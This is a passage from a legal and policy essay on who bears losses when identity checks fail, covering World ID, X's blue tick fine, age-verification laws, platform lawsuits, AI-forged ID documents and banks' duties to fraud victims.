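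Tools for Humanity's terms do not expressly prohibit selling a World ID. They prohibit fraud, deceptive practices and impersonation, and they allow the company to suspend any user at any time for any reason. A buyer who uses the credential to deceive others clearly breaches those rules, but the seller's position is less clear. The legal consequences of lending an identity also depend on much more than a contract with an issuer. The terms do not require users to indemnify the company, meaning to cover losses it suffers because of them, so the company has no contractual promise from the seller to cover other people's losses.

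Developers also have little protection. Users who lose money in a third-party app inside World's app store must settle the matter with that app's developer. In April 2026 World made the code behind World ID open source so that any app could use it (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026), but open-source licences usually exclude warranties. An app that pays for the service is in a stronger position to negotiate a guarantee.

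### When a proof is wrong

A World ID proof can be mathematically valid and still mislead a service. The Orb may have enrolled the same person twice, a thief may have taken over the holder's phone, or the holder may have sold or lent the credential to someone else.

In August 2026 the World Foundation wrote to US regulators about a proposed rule that would make issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, identify their customers. In the letter, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), the foundation warned that credentials "may also be stolen, transferred, shared" and said that proof of human presence may supplement identity verification but does not replace it.

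The proposed rule would let a stablecoin issuer rely on a customer check by another federally regulated financial institution if the two have a suitable contract and the other institution certifies its work every year. The Foundation asked regulators to keep this narrow provision separate from ordinary use of an outside provider. When a stablecoin issuer uses a service such as World's within its own checks, the Foundation wrote, the issuer "remains responsible". I think this is the clearest available answer to who bears the loss, since World's own foundation told regulators that the duty stays with the firm that accepts the proof.

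That firm may still have a claim against Tools for Humanity under its contract. A member of the public who trusted the firm usually has no contract with Tools for Humanity, so neither the $100 limit nor the arbitration clause should bind them, just as Onfido could not use OfferUp's arbitration clause against Sosa. But they would have to win a negligence claim over a purely financial loss.

The letter also asks regulators not to make firms keep raw face images or video. Storing fewer faces reduces the harm from a leak, but it also leaves less evidence after a fraud, when the firm, its provider and the victim all want to know whether the check failed or someone misused a genuine credential.

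### What regulators have ordered

Most official action against World has concerned how it collected data, especially whether people freely consented to a scan when offered tokens. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) describes several of the orders. Kenya's High Court found that the token payments had induced people to consent, and the Philippine privacy commission called the payments "undue influence". Hong Kong's commissioner called the collection itself "unnecessary and excessive".

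| Place | Date | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Stop collecting data for up to three months and block existing data |
| Portugal | March 2024 | Stop collecting data for 90 days |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning |
| South Korea | September 2024 | Pay fines of about 1.1 billion won |
| Bavaria | December 2024 | Offer proper deletion, delete some earlier data and obtain explicit consent for certain steps |
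| Brazil | January 2025 | Stop paying people for scans |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Delete the biometric data collected in the country |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspend the service |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Stop processing |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Stop scanning and delete the data of 1.2 million people |

None of these orders gave users any money. The Korean fines went to the state. Deletion does give people back some control over their data, but anyone in the EU who wants compensation must claim it under Article 82 of the GDPR, as Discord's users must.

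The Bavarian case may determine whether many of those claims can exist. Bavaria's data protection authority leads for the EU because Tools for Humanity's European subsidiary is in Bavaria. World appealed against the order and asked the courts to decide whether splitting iris codes into shares makes them anonymous, since the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If World wins on that point, a leak of the shares would give nobody a GDPR claim, although the company would still be answerable for the Orb's handling of recognisable faces. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice held, in case C-413/23 P, that data with the names removed may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether it can realistically identify the people concerned. That helps World's argument but does not settle it, because the system exists to recognise when the same eye returns.

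### Banks, Zoom calls and AI agents

In June 2026, after announcing layoffs, Tools for Humanity turned towards business clients and began to charge apps that verify their users. On 18 October it launched World ID for banking and finance, its first push into a specific industry according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026). The package combines the World ID app, World ID for Zoom and AgentKit, a tool for AI agents, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026).

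World named five early partners for the Zoom product, including the investment firms Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds, but it named no bank as a customer. Torpey points out that Pantera and Bain's crypto arm have bought WLD tokens. Their interest is therefore weak evidence that a cautious bank would trust the product.

The Zoom check compares the face image from the Orb, a fresh selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge on the participant's picture. World promotes the product by citing the case of Arup, an engineering firm where an employee transferred $25.6 million in 2024 after a video call with deepfaked colleagues.

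The badge would make that fraud harder but wouldn't rule it out. The match shows that the face on the call is the face that an Orb once scanned. Jeff John Roberts writes in Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (2026) that the badge signals that participants are who they claim to be, but unless the employer has tied that World ID to a named member of staff, a stranger with a World ID could earn a badge under the finance director's name. The badge also stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, which an employer can extend to 30 days, and someone who took over the account during that time might inherit the badge.

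No published promise entitles a firm to compensation if it loses money by trusting a false badge. Accounts of the launch mention no guarantee or insurance for business clients, though a large client may have negotiated one in its own contract. The published data terms cover only personal data. In them, Tools for Humanity commits to security measures and to telling the client about breaches that pose a material risk to people, but does not promise that matches will be accurate.

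Under those terms, Tools for Humanity's *TFH Data Processing Addendum* (2026), privacy claims also go to the client first. The client is the controller and Tools for Humanity the processor, so an employee whose face image leaks can sue the employer. The terms list face images and call details among the data that Tools for Humanity receives, and allow it to keep them until deletion under the client's agreement. Tools for Humanity tells ordinary users that it processes all biometric data for this feature on their device and retains only anonymised data. These statements conflict unless the business version works differently. Zoom promises that no data is shared with Zoom, which can be true in either case.

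Tools for Humanity may also use the images to improve its own face-matching technology if the person separately consents. Under the GDPR, a processor that uses data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. It could then owe employees compensation directly, even if the contract calls it a processor.

Consent may be as much of a problem in offices as it was in Kenya. Clients can have an Orb in the workplace for staff who have not yet scanned their irises. European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, and a regulator that considered a few tokens undue influence might see a manager's request the same way. In Illinois, an employer that collected face scans without a written release would risk the fixed damages that White Castle faced.

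AgentKit lets an AI agent show that a verified human stands behind it. A ticket seller could use this to stop one person from sending a thousand agents to buy all the tickets for a concert. AgentKit does not show what the human allowed the agent to buy. The World Foundation's letter lists the authority a person has given an agent as a separate question from whether a unique human exists. Whether the human must pay for the agent's mistakes is another legal question.

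### World's answer to its critics

Matt Moynahan, who runs GetReal Security, which competes with World in deepfake protection, argues that World built its system to give consumers digital IDs in exchange for cryptocurrency and that companies should not rely on it in their boardrooms. He objects in particular that it verifies a person at one point in time. World replied that the fourth version of World ID, released in April 2026, addressed this. A World ID now belongs to an account that can run on several devices. Users can replace a compromised key and recover a lost account, and a service can check that the same person remains present during a session.

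These changes help honest users who lose a phone. But fraudsters often target recovery in any account system, because anyone who passes as the owner gets the account. World's protection against this will depend on how well Face Auth works.

Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, told Fortune that people don't have to give the company their photo and that "Everything is open source and auditable." Outside experts can test much of the design, but a code audit cannot show that consent was voluntary, and consent was the deciding issue in the Kenyan and Philippine decisions. An audit also does not compensate anyone when a well-designed system fails.

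### Ana's seller with a World ID

If Ana's marketplace had accepted World IDs from buyers and sellers instead of asking for passports, the leak a month later would have done her little harm. The thieves would have found proofs and nullifiers, and she would not have had to replace her passport.

Ana would find it harder to recover her €8,000. The seller could not have got the badge with Ben's passport, because the Orb needs living eyes that it has not scanned before. Most likely, the seller went to an Orb in person or used somebody else's World ID. In the first case the badge was accurate, since a unique human did control the account. In the second, the Orb and the proof still worked as designed. Either way, Ana would struggle to show that Tools for Humanity had been careless.

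Ana would have a better argument if the seller had fooled the Orb with a false eye, but she would still have to persuade a court that the company had a duty to protect a stranger's purchase. If she has a World ID, the company might cite the $100 limit, but that covers her use of its services, not the seller's.

The marketplace could give the police the seller's nullifier, but Tools for Humanity cannot turn it into a name. The only name in the case would be Ben's, from the bank account opened with his passport. He would be no better off with the bank, but nothing would connect him to the badge.

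Ana could still argue that the marketplace's "verified person" badge led her to expect more than proof that the seller was human. If she won, the marketplace would have little chance of passing the cost on to Tools for Humanity, because the proof it received was true. The marketplace could block the seller's World ID, and the seller would then need someone else's to open another account.

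## Platforms that promise or must perform checks: X's blue tick and age verification

Ana paid a seller she didn't know because a marketplace had put a "verified person" badge on their profile. What the marketplace owes her depends largely on what it promised with that badge. EU regulators have already punished the social network X over its blue tick.

### X's blue tick

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, the blue tick marked politicians, journalists, companies and other well-known accounts whose identity staff had confirmed. Musk began selling it by subscription. Within days someone bought a tick for an account posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free, and the real company apologised for the confusion.

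On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's rulebook for online platforms. It was the Commission's first such decision under the act. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, writes that the Commission found three breaches, one of them involving the blue tick, and set the fine according to their gravity, duration and impact. The other two concerned X's public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its data, so the tick accounts for only part of the fine.

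Article 25 of the DSA forbids platforms to design their services in a way that deceives or manipulates users. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports the Commission's objection that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Commission accepted that the DSA does not oblige a platform to verify its users. X could have dropped the tick or sold it as a mark of a paying subscriber. It broke the law because it gave unchecked accounts a symbol that for years had told users an account had been checked.

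It was enough that the design could expose people to scams and manipulation, so the Commission did not have to find a user who had lost money. That makes the rule easy for a regulator to enforce.

When the Commission first set out its case in July 2024, Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, replied that a system open to everybody was better than one that verified a privileged few. Her criticism of the old Twitter was fair, since outsiders found its rules for choosing whom to verify opaque, but it did not address the complaint that the new tick verified nobody. After the fine, Musk called for the EU's abolition and X blocked the Commission's advertising account, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*.

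X then asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, alleging a superficial investigation, procedural errors and a strained reading of the DSA. One serious argument available to X is that the Commission used the wrong law. Article 25 does not apply to practices that the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices already covers, and a misleading label on a paid subscription looks like a classic case for that law. If the court agreed, selling the tick might still be unlawful under the older law.

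In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in the case. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). EU member states have a right to join such a case, but an outsider must show an interest in the result. The case was still pending that month, and an appeal does not by itself suspend a fine.

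The decision doesn't settle how good a check must be before a platform may advertise it. Meta's Facebook badge does require a selfie check, so it means more than X's blue tick did. But a buyer on Marketplace may think it means that Meta knows who the seller is. A court would ask what an ordinary user understands by the badge, and would give Meta's small print less weight than the symbol itself.

### Australia: reasonable steps

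A platform can avoid the blue tick problem by making no promises, but it must still carry out any checks the law requires. The main example is age checks.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The list initially included Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X and Reddit. The maximum penalty for a company was A$49.5 million when the law took effect. Neither children who get round the limit nor their parents face a penalty.

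The act does not define reasonable steps, but the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has issued guidance. Under the guidance, a platform can't rely only on the date of birth a user gives. It should look for signs that existing users are under age, close their accounts, make it hard for them to open new ones, and give adults who are wrongly removed a way to appeal. Platforms are not expected to verify the age of every user, and they can combine several methods, such as estimating age from a face and asking for a document only when the estimate is close to 16.

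Suppose a 14-year-old gets an account because an older brother takes the face test. The platform has not broken the law merely because the check was fooled. The regulator would ask whether the platform had chosen a sensible test and whether it had ignored later evidence, such as classmates' messages or a birthday post. If a platform has a million under-age users and its methods catch 95% of them, 50,000 children remain. The platform may still have complied, but probably not if it ignored reports about those children.

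The rule allows for mistakes, which every age check makes. Face estimation is often wrong by a year or two, so a platform that sets its threshold high enough to exclude nearly every 15-year-old will also turn away many 17-year-olds. A rule that punished every mistake would push platforms towards demanding passports from everyone. The Australian act guards against this by barring platforms from making a government identity document the only way to prove age. Platforms must also destroy information collected for an age check once it has served its purpose, which would have left far less to steal in the Discord breach.

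In January 2026 the regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts. The figure does not measure how many children opened new accounts. By the end of March the regulator had serious doubts about whether Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were complying, and was investigating them. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's High Court, arguing among other things that it burdens political communication.

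Families receive none of the penalty. If an adult harms a child through an account that the platform should have closed, the parents have to sue under ordinary negligence law. Proof that the platform failed to take the steps the regulator expects would help them, but they would still have to show that the failure caused the harm.

### California: a signal that may be wrong

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, moves the age check from the platform to the phone or computer. As signed, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

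When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth. It then puts the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. An app's developer must request this age group when a user downloads and launches the app. The app receives the age group without needing a passport, a selfie or the date of birth. However, a parent usually enters the age, and nobody checks that it is correct.

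An operating system provider or app store that makes a good-faith effort to comply with the act "shall not be liable for an erroneous signal indicating a user's age range" or for what a developer does after receiving the signal. The good-faith test takes account of available technology and of technical limits and outages. The act also excludes liability that arises when someone other than the registered user uses the device. For example, a father who hands his unlocked tablet to his daughter creates no claim under the act against Apple, Google or the app.

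Developers get less protection. The act treats a developer that receives a signal as knowing the user's age group. If the signal shows that a user is 12, the developer can't plead ignorance if accused of unlawfully collecting a child's data. If the signal wrongly shows that a 12-year-old is an adult, the developer may generally rely on it unless its own records contain clear and convincing evidence of the true age. For example, a game developer has reason to check again if the user has entered a school year and a birthday in their profile.

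Only California's attorney general can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. A developer that ignored the signals of 10,000 children could owe up to $25 million if it was negligent and up to $75 million if it did so intentionally. Australia's regulator, by contrast, assesses whether a platform's system as a whole was reasonable.

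Utah's 2025 app store law requires the app store to verify ages and gives a defence to a developer that relied in good faith on the store's information. That is a reliance rule in the strict sense, because it protects the party that trusted somebody else's check. California's clearest shield instead protects the company that sent the age signal. In both states, a family whose child got through on a false age may find that each company acted properly and none has to pay.

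When Newsom signed the California act, he asked legislators to amend it during 2026, mainly because families share accounts and use one profile on several devices. Early that year, developers of Linux, the free operating system, also objected that some of its many volunteer-built versions have no user accounts of the kind the act assumes. A penalty per child makes sense against Apple, but a volunteer project has no money to pay it and may tell Californians not to use its software.

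California's act requires only a stated age and lets anyone use the app. This makes the check much weaker but should help the act in court. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores verify every user's age and get parents' consent for minors' downloads, ruling that it probably violated free speech.

### When the statement about the check is the wrong

American states have also taken action against platforms over what they tell parents. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, subpoenaed Discord in March 2026 for records of how it marketed itself to children and enforced its age requirements, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Discord over Child Safety Concerns*. He sued on 15 October, claiming that Discord does too little to protect minors from sexual predators, according to WLRN's *Florida AG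 Uthmeier files suit against Discord* (2026). McConvey lists the claims as negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance.

For negligence, Florida has to show that Discord owed its users a duty of care and breached it. Public nuisance is an old claim for harm to a whole community, such as a blocked road, and American courts have disagreed about how far it applies to modern products. The deceptive practices claim is the most straightforward, because Florida has to show that Discord's statements about safety were likely to mislead a reasonable parent, without having to trace any one child's injury to them.

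Other states had made similar claims. Nevada sued on 5 May 2026, blaming Discord's lack of age verification, among other things, for putting children in danger (Nevada Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ford Sues Online Platform Discord*, 2026). Texas followed on 22 May, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a court order that would force Discord to verify ages (PPC Land, 2026). The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, filed four days before his runoff for a US Senate nomination, and Indiana and New Jersey had also sued (Texas Tribune, 2026). An election is a reason to read the press releases with care, but states run by both parties have brought these cases.

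Discord's age checks led to the 2025 leak and the lawsuits that followed. In February 2026 the company began to extend age verification but postponed the rollout the same month, saying it wanted to offer more ways to verify and be more open about its vendors, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Eight months later Florida sued it over age verification. Because a company can be liable for checking badly as well as for not checking, it has a strong reason to choose methods that keep no documents.

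Florida had used the same approach against Roblox, a gaming platform popular with young children. Its December 2025 complaint alleged that Roblox had broken the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices by failing to verify ages or get parental consent at signup (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Says Roblox Failed to Protect Kids From Predators*, 2025). *Attorney General James Uthmeier Sues Roblox for Misrepresenting Platform's Safety* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2025) emphasized what Roblox had told parents.

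Law360's *Investors Say Roblox Misled With 'Bullish' Age-Check Claims* describes a proposed class action against Roblox, its chief executive and its finance chief. The investors allege that the company was too optimistic about its growth after it introduced age checks, and that its share price fell by nearly 20% once the truth came out. A California federal judge has since combined the cases and appointed lead lawyers, and the investors put their losses at $48 million, according to Law360's *2 Firms To Lead Roblox Age-Verification Investor Action*.

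The investors in the Roblox case do not have to show that the age checks failed. They blame the checks for the fall in the share price, and checks that worked perfectly could still have driven away users and reduced revenue. To win, the investors must prove that the executives made a false or misleading statement of fact, knew it was misleading or were reckless about it, and so caused the loss. American courts usually dismiss claims over vague optimism, and a 1995 statute protects many forecasts if the company added meaningful warnings. "Bullish" remarks alone will probably not be enough. Internal figures showing that executives already knew users were leaving would help the investors far more.

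A Roblox shareholder who lost money because of the age checks may have a clearer route to compensation than a parent whose child came to harm without them, because securities law covers the shareholder's loss directly, while the parent must first overcome Roblox's Section 230 defense.

### Getting round Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service cannot "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else supplied. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the site. Courts have extended this protection well beyond defamation, to almost any claim that would make a platform monitor, block or remove what its users say.

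Section 230, which protects US platforms from liability for users' content, has usually defeated claims about missing checks. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a 13-year-old girl had told the social network she was 18, and a man she met through it sexually assaulted her. Her mother argued that MySpace should have verified ages. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the claim was really about the messages the two had exchanged, and rejected it. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former boyfriend had set up fake profiles in his name on a dating app and sent more than a thousand strangers to his home and workplace. The man argued that the app was a defective product because it had no adequate way to stop impersonation. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against him.

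Lawyers kept trying to use product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for dangerous designs. The argument has worked where the harm came from something the platform built, regardless of what users posted. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and, they said, encouraged reckless driving. The federal appeals court for California and other western states let the case go ahead. A year later, a judge in Oregon allowed a girl to sue Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, over matching her at age 11 with an adult who abused her. The judge reasoned that Omegle could have avoided pairing children with adults without reviewing what users said.

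*Doe v. Grindr* (2025) looks very similar but went the other way. A 15-year-old boy had claimed to be an adult, and four men he met through the app raped him. The same western appeals court rejected his design claim because the duty he proposed would have required Grindr to stop certain users from communicating. The difference between matching people and carrying their messages is small, and another panel of judges could have drawn the line elsewhere.

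A California woman who says predators groomed her on Discord at 15 and on Instagram at 17 is now testing that line against Discord and Meta. Stan (2026), in *Discord and Meta sued as products, not as publishers*, reports that her 57-page complaint, filed in San Francisco in April, makes six claims, none of them about publishing content. She alleges that Discord refused to introduce age checks because it wanted to keep signing up easy. Proving this would help her negligence claim by showing that Discord made a deliberate choice. It would do less to overcome *MySpace*, which also centred on a missing check.

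Juries have been more sympathetic to plaintiffs than appeals courts have. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services, in a case brought by a young woman who said they had harmed her as a child. In the same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. Later that year Meta reached a $17.1 billion settlement with other state attorneys general. Florida is now asking a court to make Meta verify ages, arguing that the settlement shows the company can do so (Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features*).

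The New Mexico case succeeded where Section 230 is weakest, because a platform's promise is its own speech. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states let a woman sue because a Yahoo employee had allegedly promised to take down fake profiles of her and had not done it. *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) involved an anonymous messaging app that had told users it would unmask and ban bullies but allegedly never did. The same court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims that the app was defective but allowed their claims that the company had misled them. The promise has to be specific, though. Grindr's statement about offering a safe environment was too vague to support the claim of a boy who sued the company.

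American law therefore gives platforms a reason to say little about age checks. A platform that never mentions them has a good chance of defeating a claim that it should have had them, while one that advertises them may be liable if its practice falls short. The Commission's decision on X has a similar effect, but the EU also requires some checks regardless of what a platform says.

### The marketplace's badge

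Ana is in the EU, so Section 230 does not protect the marketplace. The DSA has its own liability exemption for companies that store what users post. It covers the seller's listing as long as the marketplace did not know the listing was fraudulent, but it should not cover the badge, because the marketplace awarded that itself.

If the seller had been a business, the DSA would have required the marketplace to collect a name, address, identity document and payment details, and to make its best efforts to assess whether they were reliable. The seller posed as a private person, so that duty did not apply. In December 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a Romanian site that had published a fake advertisement offering a woman's sexual services (C-492/23). The court held that the site should have checked, before publication, whether the advertiser was the woman whose data appeared. But that ruling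 concerned sensitive personal data, which an ordinary sales listing does not contain.

Ana's case therefore depends on the badge. Article 54 of the DSA lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of the act, so she could argue that the badge deceived her as X's tick deceived its users. The comparison is weak because X checked nothing that mattered, while the marketplace's vendor did compare a face with a passport but was fooled.

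She has a stronger case under the older law on unfair commercial practices, which also covers companies that pass on false information in good faith. In case C-435/11 (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised exclusive rights to certain hotels, relying on the hotels' contractual assurances, which turned out to be false. The Court of Justice held that the advertisement was misleading even though the agency had taken proper care. Likewise, the marketplace can't defend its badge merely by saying it trusted a reputable vendor.

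The marketplace will argue that "verified person" means only that a human controls the account, which was true. Ana will reply, probably rightly, that a site which demands a passport gives buyers the impression that it knows who the seller is. Compensation will be harder to get. EU law requires countries to give misled consumers a remedy but lets them set the conditions. In Germany, for example, a consumer has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Because the marketplace chose its vendor carefully, it may not have to pay under such a rule, even if the badge was misleading.

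If other buyers had already reported the seller, or the vendor had warned that AI-made faces were getting through, the marketplace would have been careless to leave the badge in place, and Ana could expect to recover most or all of her €8,000. If the marketplace had no warning and had clearly told buyers to use its protected payment system, a court might award her little or nothing, because she chose to pay by bank transfer.

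If the marketplace has to pay, it can try to recover the money from its vendor. Ana's payment was €8,000, while the vendor may have earned a euro or two from the check, so vendors have good reason to limit their liability by contract. The marketplace would probably bear most of the loss.

Ana may find it easier to claim from a bank. EU payment rules agreed in November 2025 would then let the bank recover its money from the platform in some cases.

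## AI-made identity documents and the bank that accepts them

Ana's €8,000 went into a bank account in Ben's name. The bank was subject to KYC (know your customer) rules, which legally require banks and similar firms to identify their customers. It did carry out a check, but it accepted an artificial face and a scan of Ben's passport. Convincing forgeries took skill and time to make until an underground website called OnlyFake began selling them for $15.

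### OnlyFake

OnlyFake sold pictures of identity documents that did not exist. A customer entered a name and other details and within minutes had what looked like a scan or phone photo of a genuine passport or driving licence. In February 2024 a reporter used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, according to 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. Coinspeaker's *AI-Generated IDs for $15 Threaten Crypto Exchange KYC Standards* reports that OKX denied any part in fraud, and that OnlyFake's users claimed on Telegram to have opened accounts at other exchanges and at PayPal. These anonymous claims are weak evidence, and one successful test doesn't show how many fakes OKX caught.

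The site went offline after the report. Romania extradited its Ukrainian creator, Yurii Nazarenko, to the United States in September 2025. On 26 February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*). He faced up to 15 years in prison, but in June a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody (Law360, *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*).

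Nazarenko told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that he began by altering scans by hand, spending up to a week on a single document. He then made templates and built a website that filled them in automatically, and he added generative AI once it became widely available. Ordinary software had already sped up his forgery business before he used AI, so a bank that looks only for traces of AI will miss some of the fakes.

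Nobody knows how many documents OnlyFake sold. The site claimed it could make 20,000 a day, while prosecutors counted at least 10,000 between 2021 and 2024. At $15 each, $1.2 million would have bought 80,000, or more with the site's bulk discounts. The true number is probably well above the prosecutors' minimum but far below what the site's claim implies.

The forfeited money goes to the US government. US law lets crime victims ask for a share, but someone whose savings passed through an account opened with an OnlyFake document would first have to find out where the document came from, and the bank's file would show only a picture of a passport.

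### Deepfakes at account opening

A man from Amsterdam opened dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO, a major Dutch bank, with other people's identity documents and doctored selfies, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the documents came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent copies of their ID at the supposed landlord's request. The bank noticed when an application combined a woman's identity document with a man's face.

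Criminals used some of the accounts for help-desk fraud, in which a caller posing as bank staff persuades people to move their money (Drimble, *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers*, 2026). In June 2026 the Amsterdam court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, six months of them suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000 (Drimble, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026). That is about €280 for each of the 47 accounts. Police arrested another suspect on 28 October in what appears to be the same case (Omroep Flevoland, *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank*).

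FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, reported that suspected deepfakes had appeared more often in banks' suspicious activity reports since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identity documents that banks suspected were AI-made, and had used the accounts to collect and launder money from other frauds. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they rechecked a customer's original paperwork.

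The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets global standards against money laundering, examined weaknesses in banks' defences in its December 2025 report *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*. In June 2026 India's cybercrime centre urged banks and payment firms to strengthen their checks on new customers immediately (The New Indian Express, *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs*, 2026). A month later FinCEN (2026) told banks to watch for fraud rings that use stolen and fraudulent identities to obtain US student aid.

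Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, quotes the US standards agency NIST as saying that FinCEN linked $212 billion to identity-related suspicious activity in 2021, and that the figure reached as much as $394 billion by 2023. These are sums that banks flagged as suspicious, so they don't measure losses, and they include much that had nothing to do with deepfakes.

### Whom the duty protects

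Under the US Customer Identification Program rule, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. When regulators adopted the rule in 2003, they explained that a bank need not establish whether a document was validly issued, but must take obvious signs of fraud into account. This standard suited a time when most customers handed a card across a counter, but a good AI-made picture of a document has no obvious signs of fraud.

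The bank's procedures must also provide other ways to check customers who never appear in person, such as comparing their details with a credit bureau's records. That comparison would catch an invented person, but it would not have caught the man who posed as Ben, because Ben's name, address and passport number were all genuine.

Legislators wrote these rules mainly so police can follow criminal money, and a bank owes the duty to the state. If it fails, a regulator can fine it or restrict its business, but Ana can't use the rules to recover her €8,000. American courts have repeatedly held that the Bank Secrecy Act, the statute behind the US rule, gives private people no right to sue. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation also contains no right to compensation like the one in Article 82 of the GDPR. A victim needs another basis for the claim, usually negligence if the victim isn't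 the bank's customer.

### Can a stranger sue the bank?

American courts mostly hold that a bank is not liable for negligence to non-customers defrauded by one of its account holders. In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia* (2002), an investor sent money to an account that a fraudster had opened under a name that included "Bear Stearns", then a famous investment bank. The investor argued that Wachovia should have noticed. A federal appeals court held that a bank generally owes a duty of care to its own customers, not to everyone a customer might defraud.

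Banks are more exposed when they ignore warnings. In *Lerner v. Fleet Bank* (2006), a New York lawyer had stolen investors' money through accounts meant to hold clients' funds. Cheques on those accounts had bounced, and the banks allegedly failed to report this, as the state required, to a fund that compensates clients whose lawyers steal from them. The federal appeals court in New York let negligence claims against the banks go ahead because the bounced cheques were a clear sign that the lawyer was misusing other people's money. A victim can also sue a bank for helping a fraud, but most courts then require proof that the bank actually knew about it.

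People in Ben's position have done a little better. In *Patrick v. Union State Bank* (1996), a woman used Bridgette Patrick's lost driving licence to open an account in Patrick's name, then wrote bad cheques. The police arrested and jailed Patrick. Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that a bank owes reasonable care to the person whose name and identification it accepts. South Carolina's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), where banks had issued credit cards to an impostor. It found the connection between a card issuer and a potential victim of identity theft too remote to create a duty, and most states that have considered the question agree.

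English courts are at least as strict. In *Customs and Excise v Barclays Bank* (2006), the tax authority had obtained court orders freezing two companies' accounts and had notified Barclays, which carelessly let money out of the accounts within hours. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Barclays owed the tax authority no duty of care, even though the bank knew exactly who would lose from its mistake. Ben's bank knew far less about Ana.

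In 2025 the High Court ruled on a claim closer to Ana's. CCP Graduate School had paid more than £400,000 to fraudsters with an account at Santander and argued that Santander should have taken reasonable steps to get the money back once it had reason to suspect fraud. The court held that a receiving bank owes no such duty to someone who is not its customer.

Other European countries may be more generous to victims. In Safe Haven (2005), the Dutch Supreme Court held that a bank can owe a duty to people who are not its customers. The bank had realised that a customer might be taking investors' money without a licence, so it should have investigated. Because the duty came from what the bank had noticed, a bank that was fooled when it opened the account and saw nothing odd afterwards would have a good defence even in the Netherlands.

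The case for a wider duty is that only the bank can inspect the document. Ana sees an account number, while the bank sees the passport, the selfie and every payment that follows. The bank can also spread the cost of better checks across millions of customers, and it can easily foresee that an account opened under a false name will be used against somebody.

Judges worry about how far such a duty would reach. One account can receive money from hundreds of victims, so a single missed forgery could make the bank repay far more than it earned from the account. The bank also didn't deceive anyone, and courts rarely hold one party liable in negligence for a stranger's crime. Banks might respond by refusing people who have unusual documents or few of them, which would leave some without an account.

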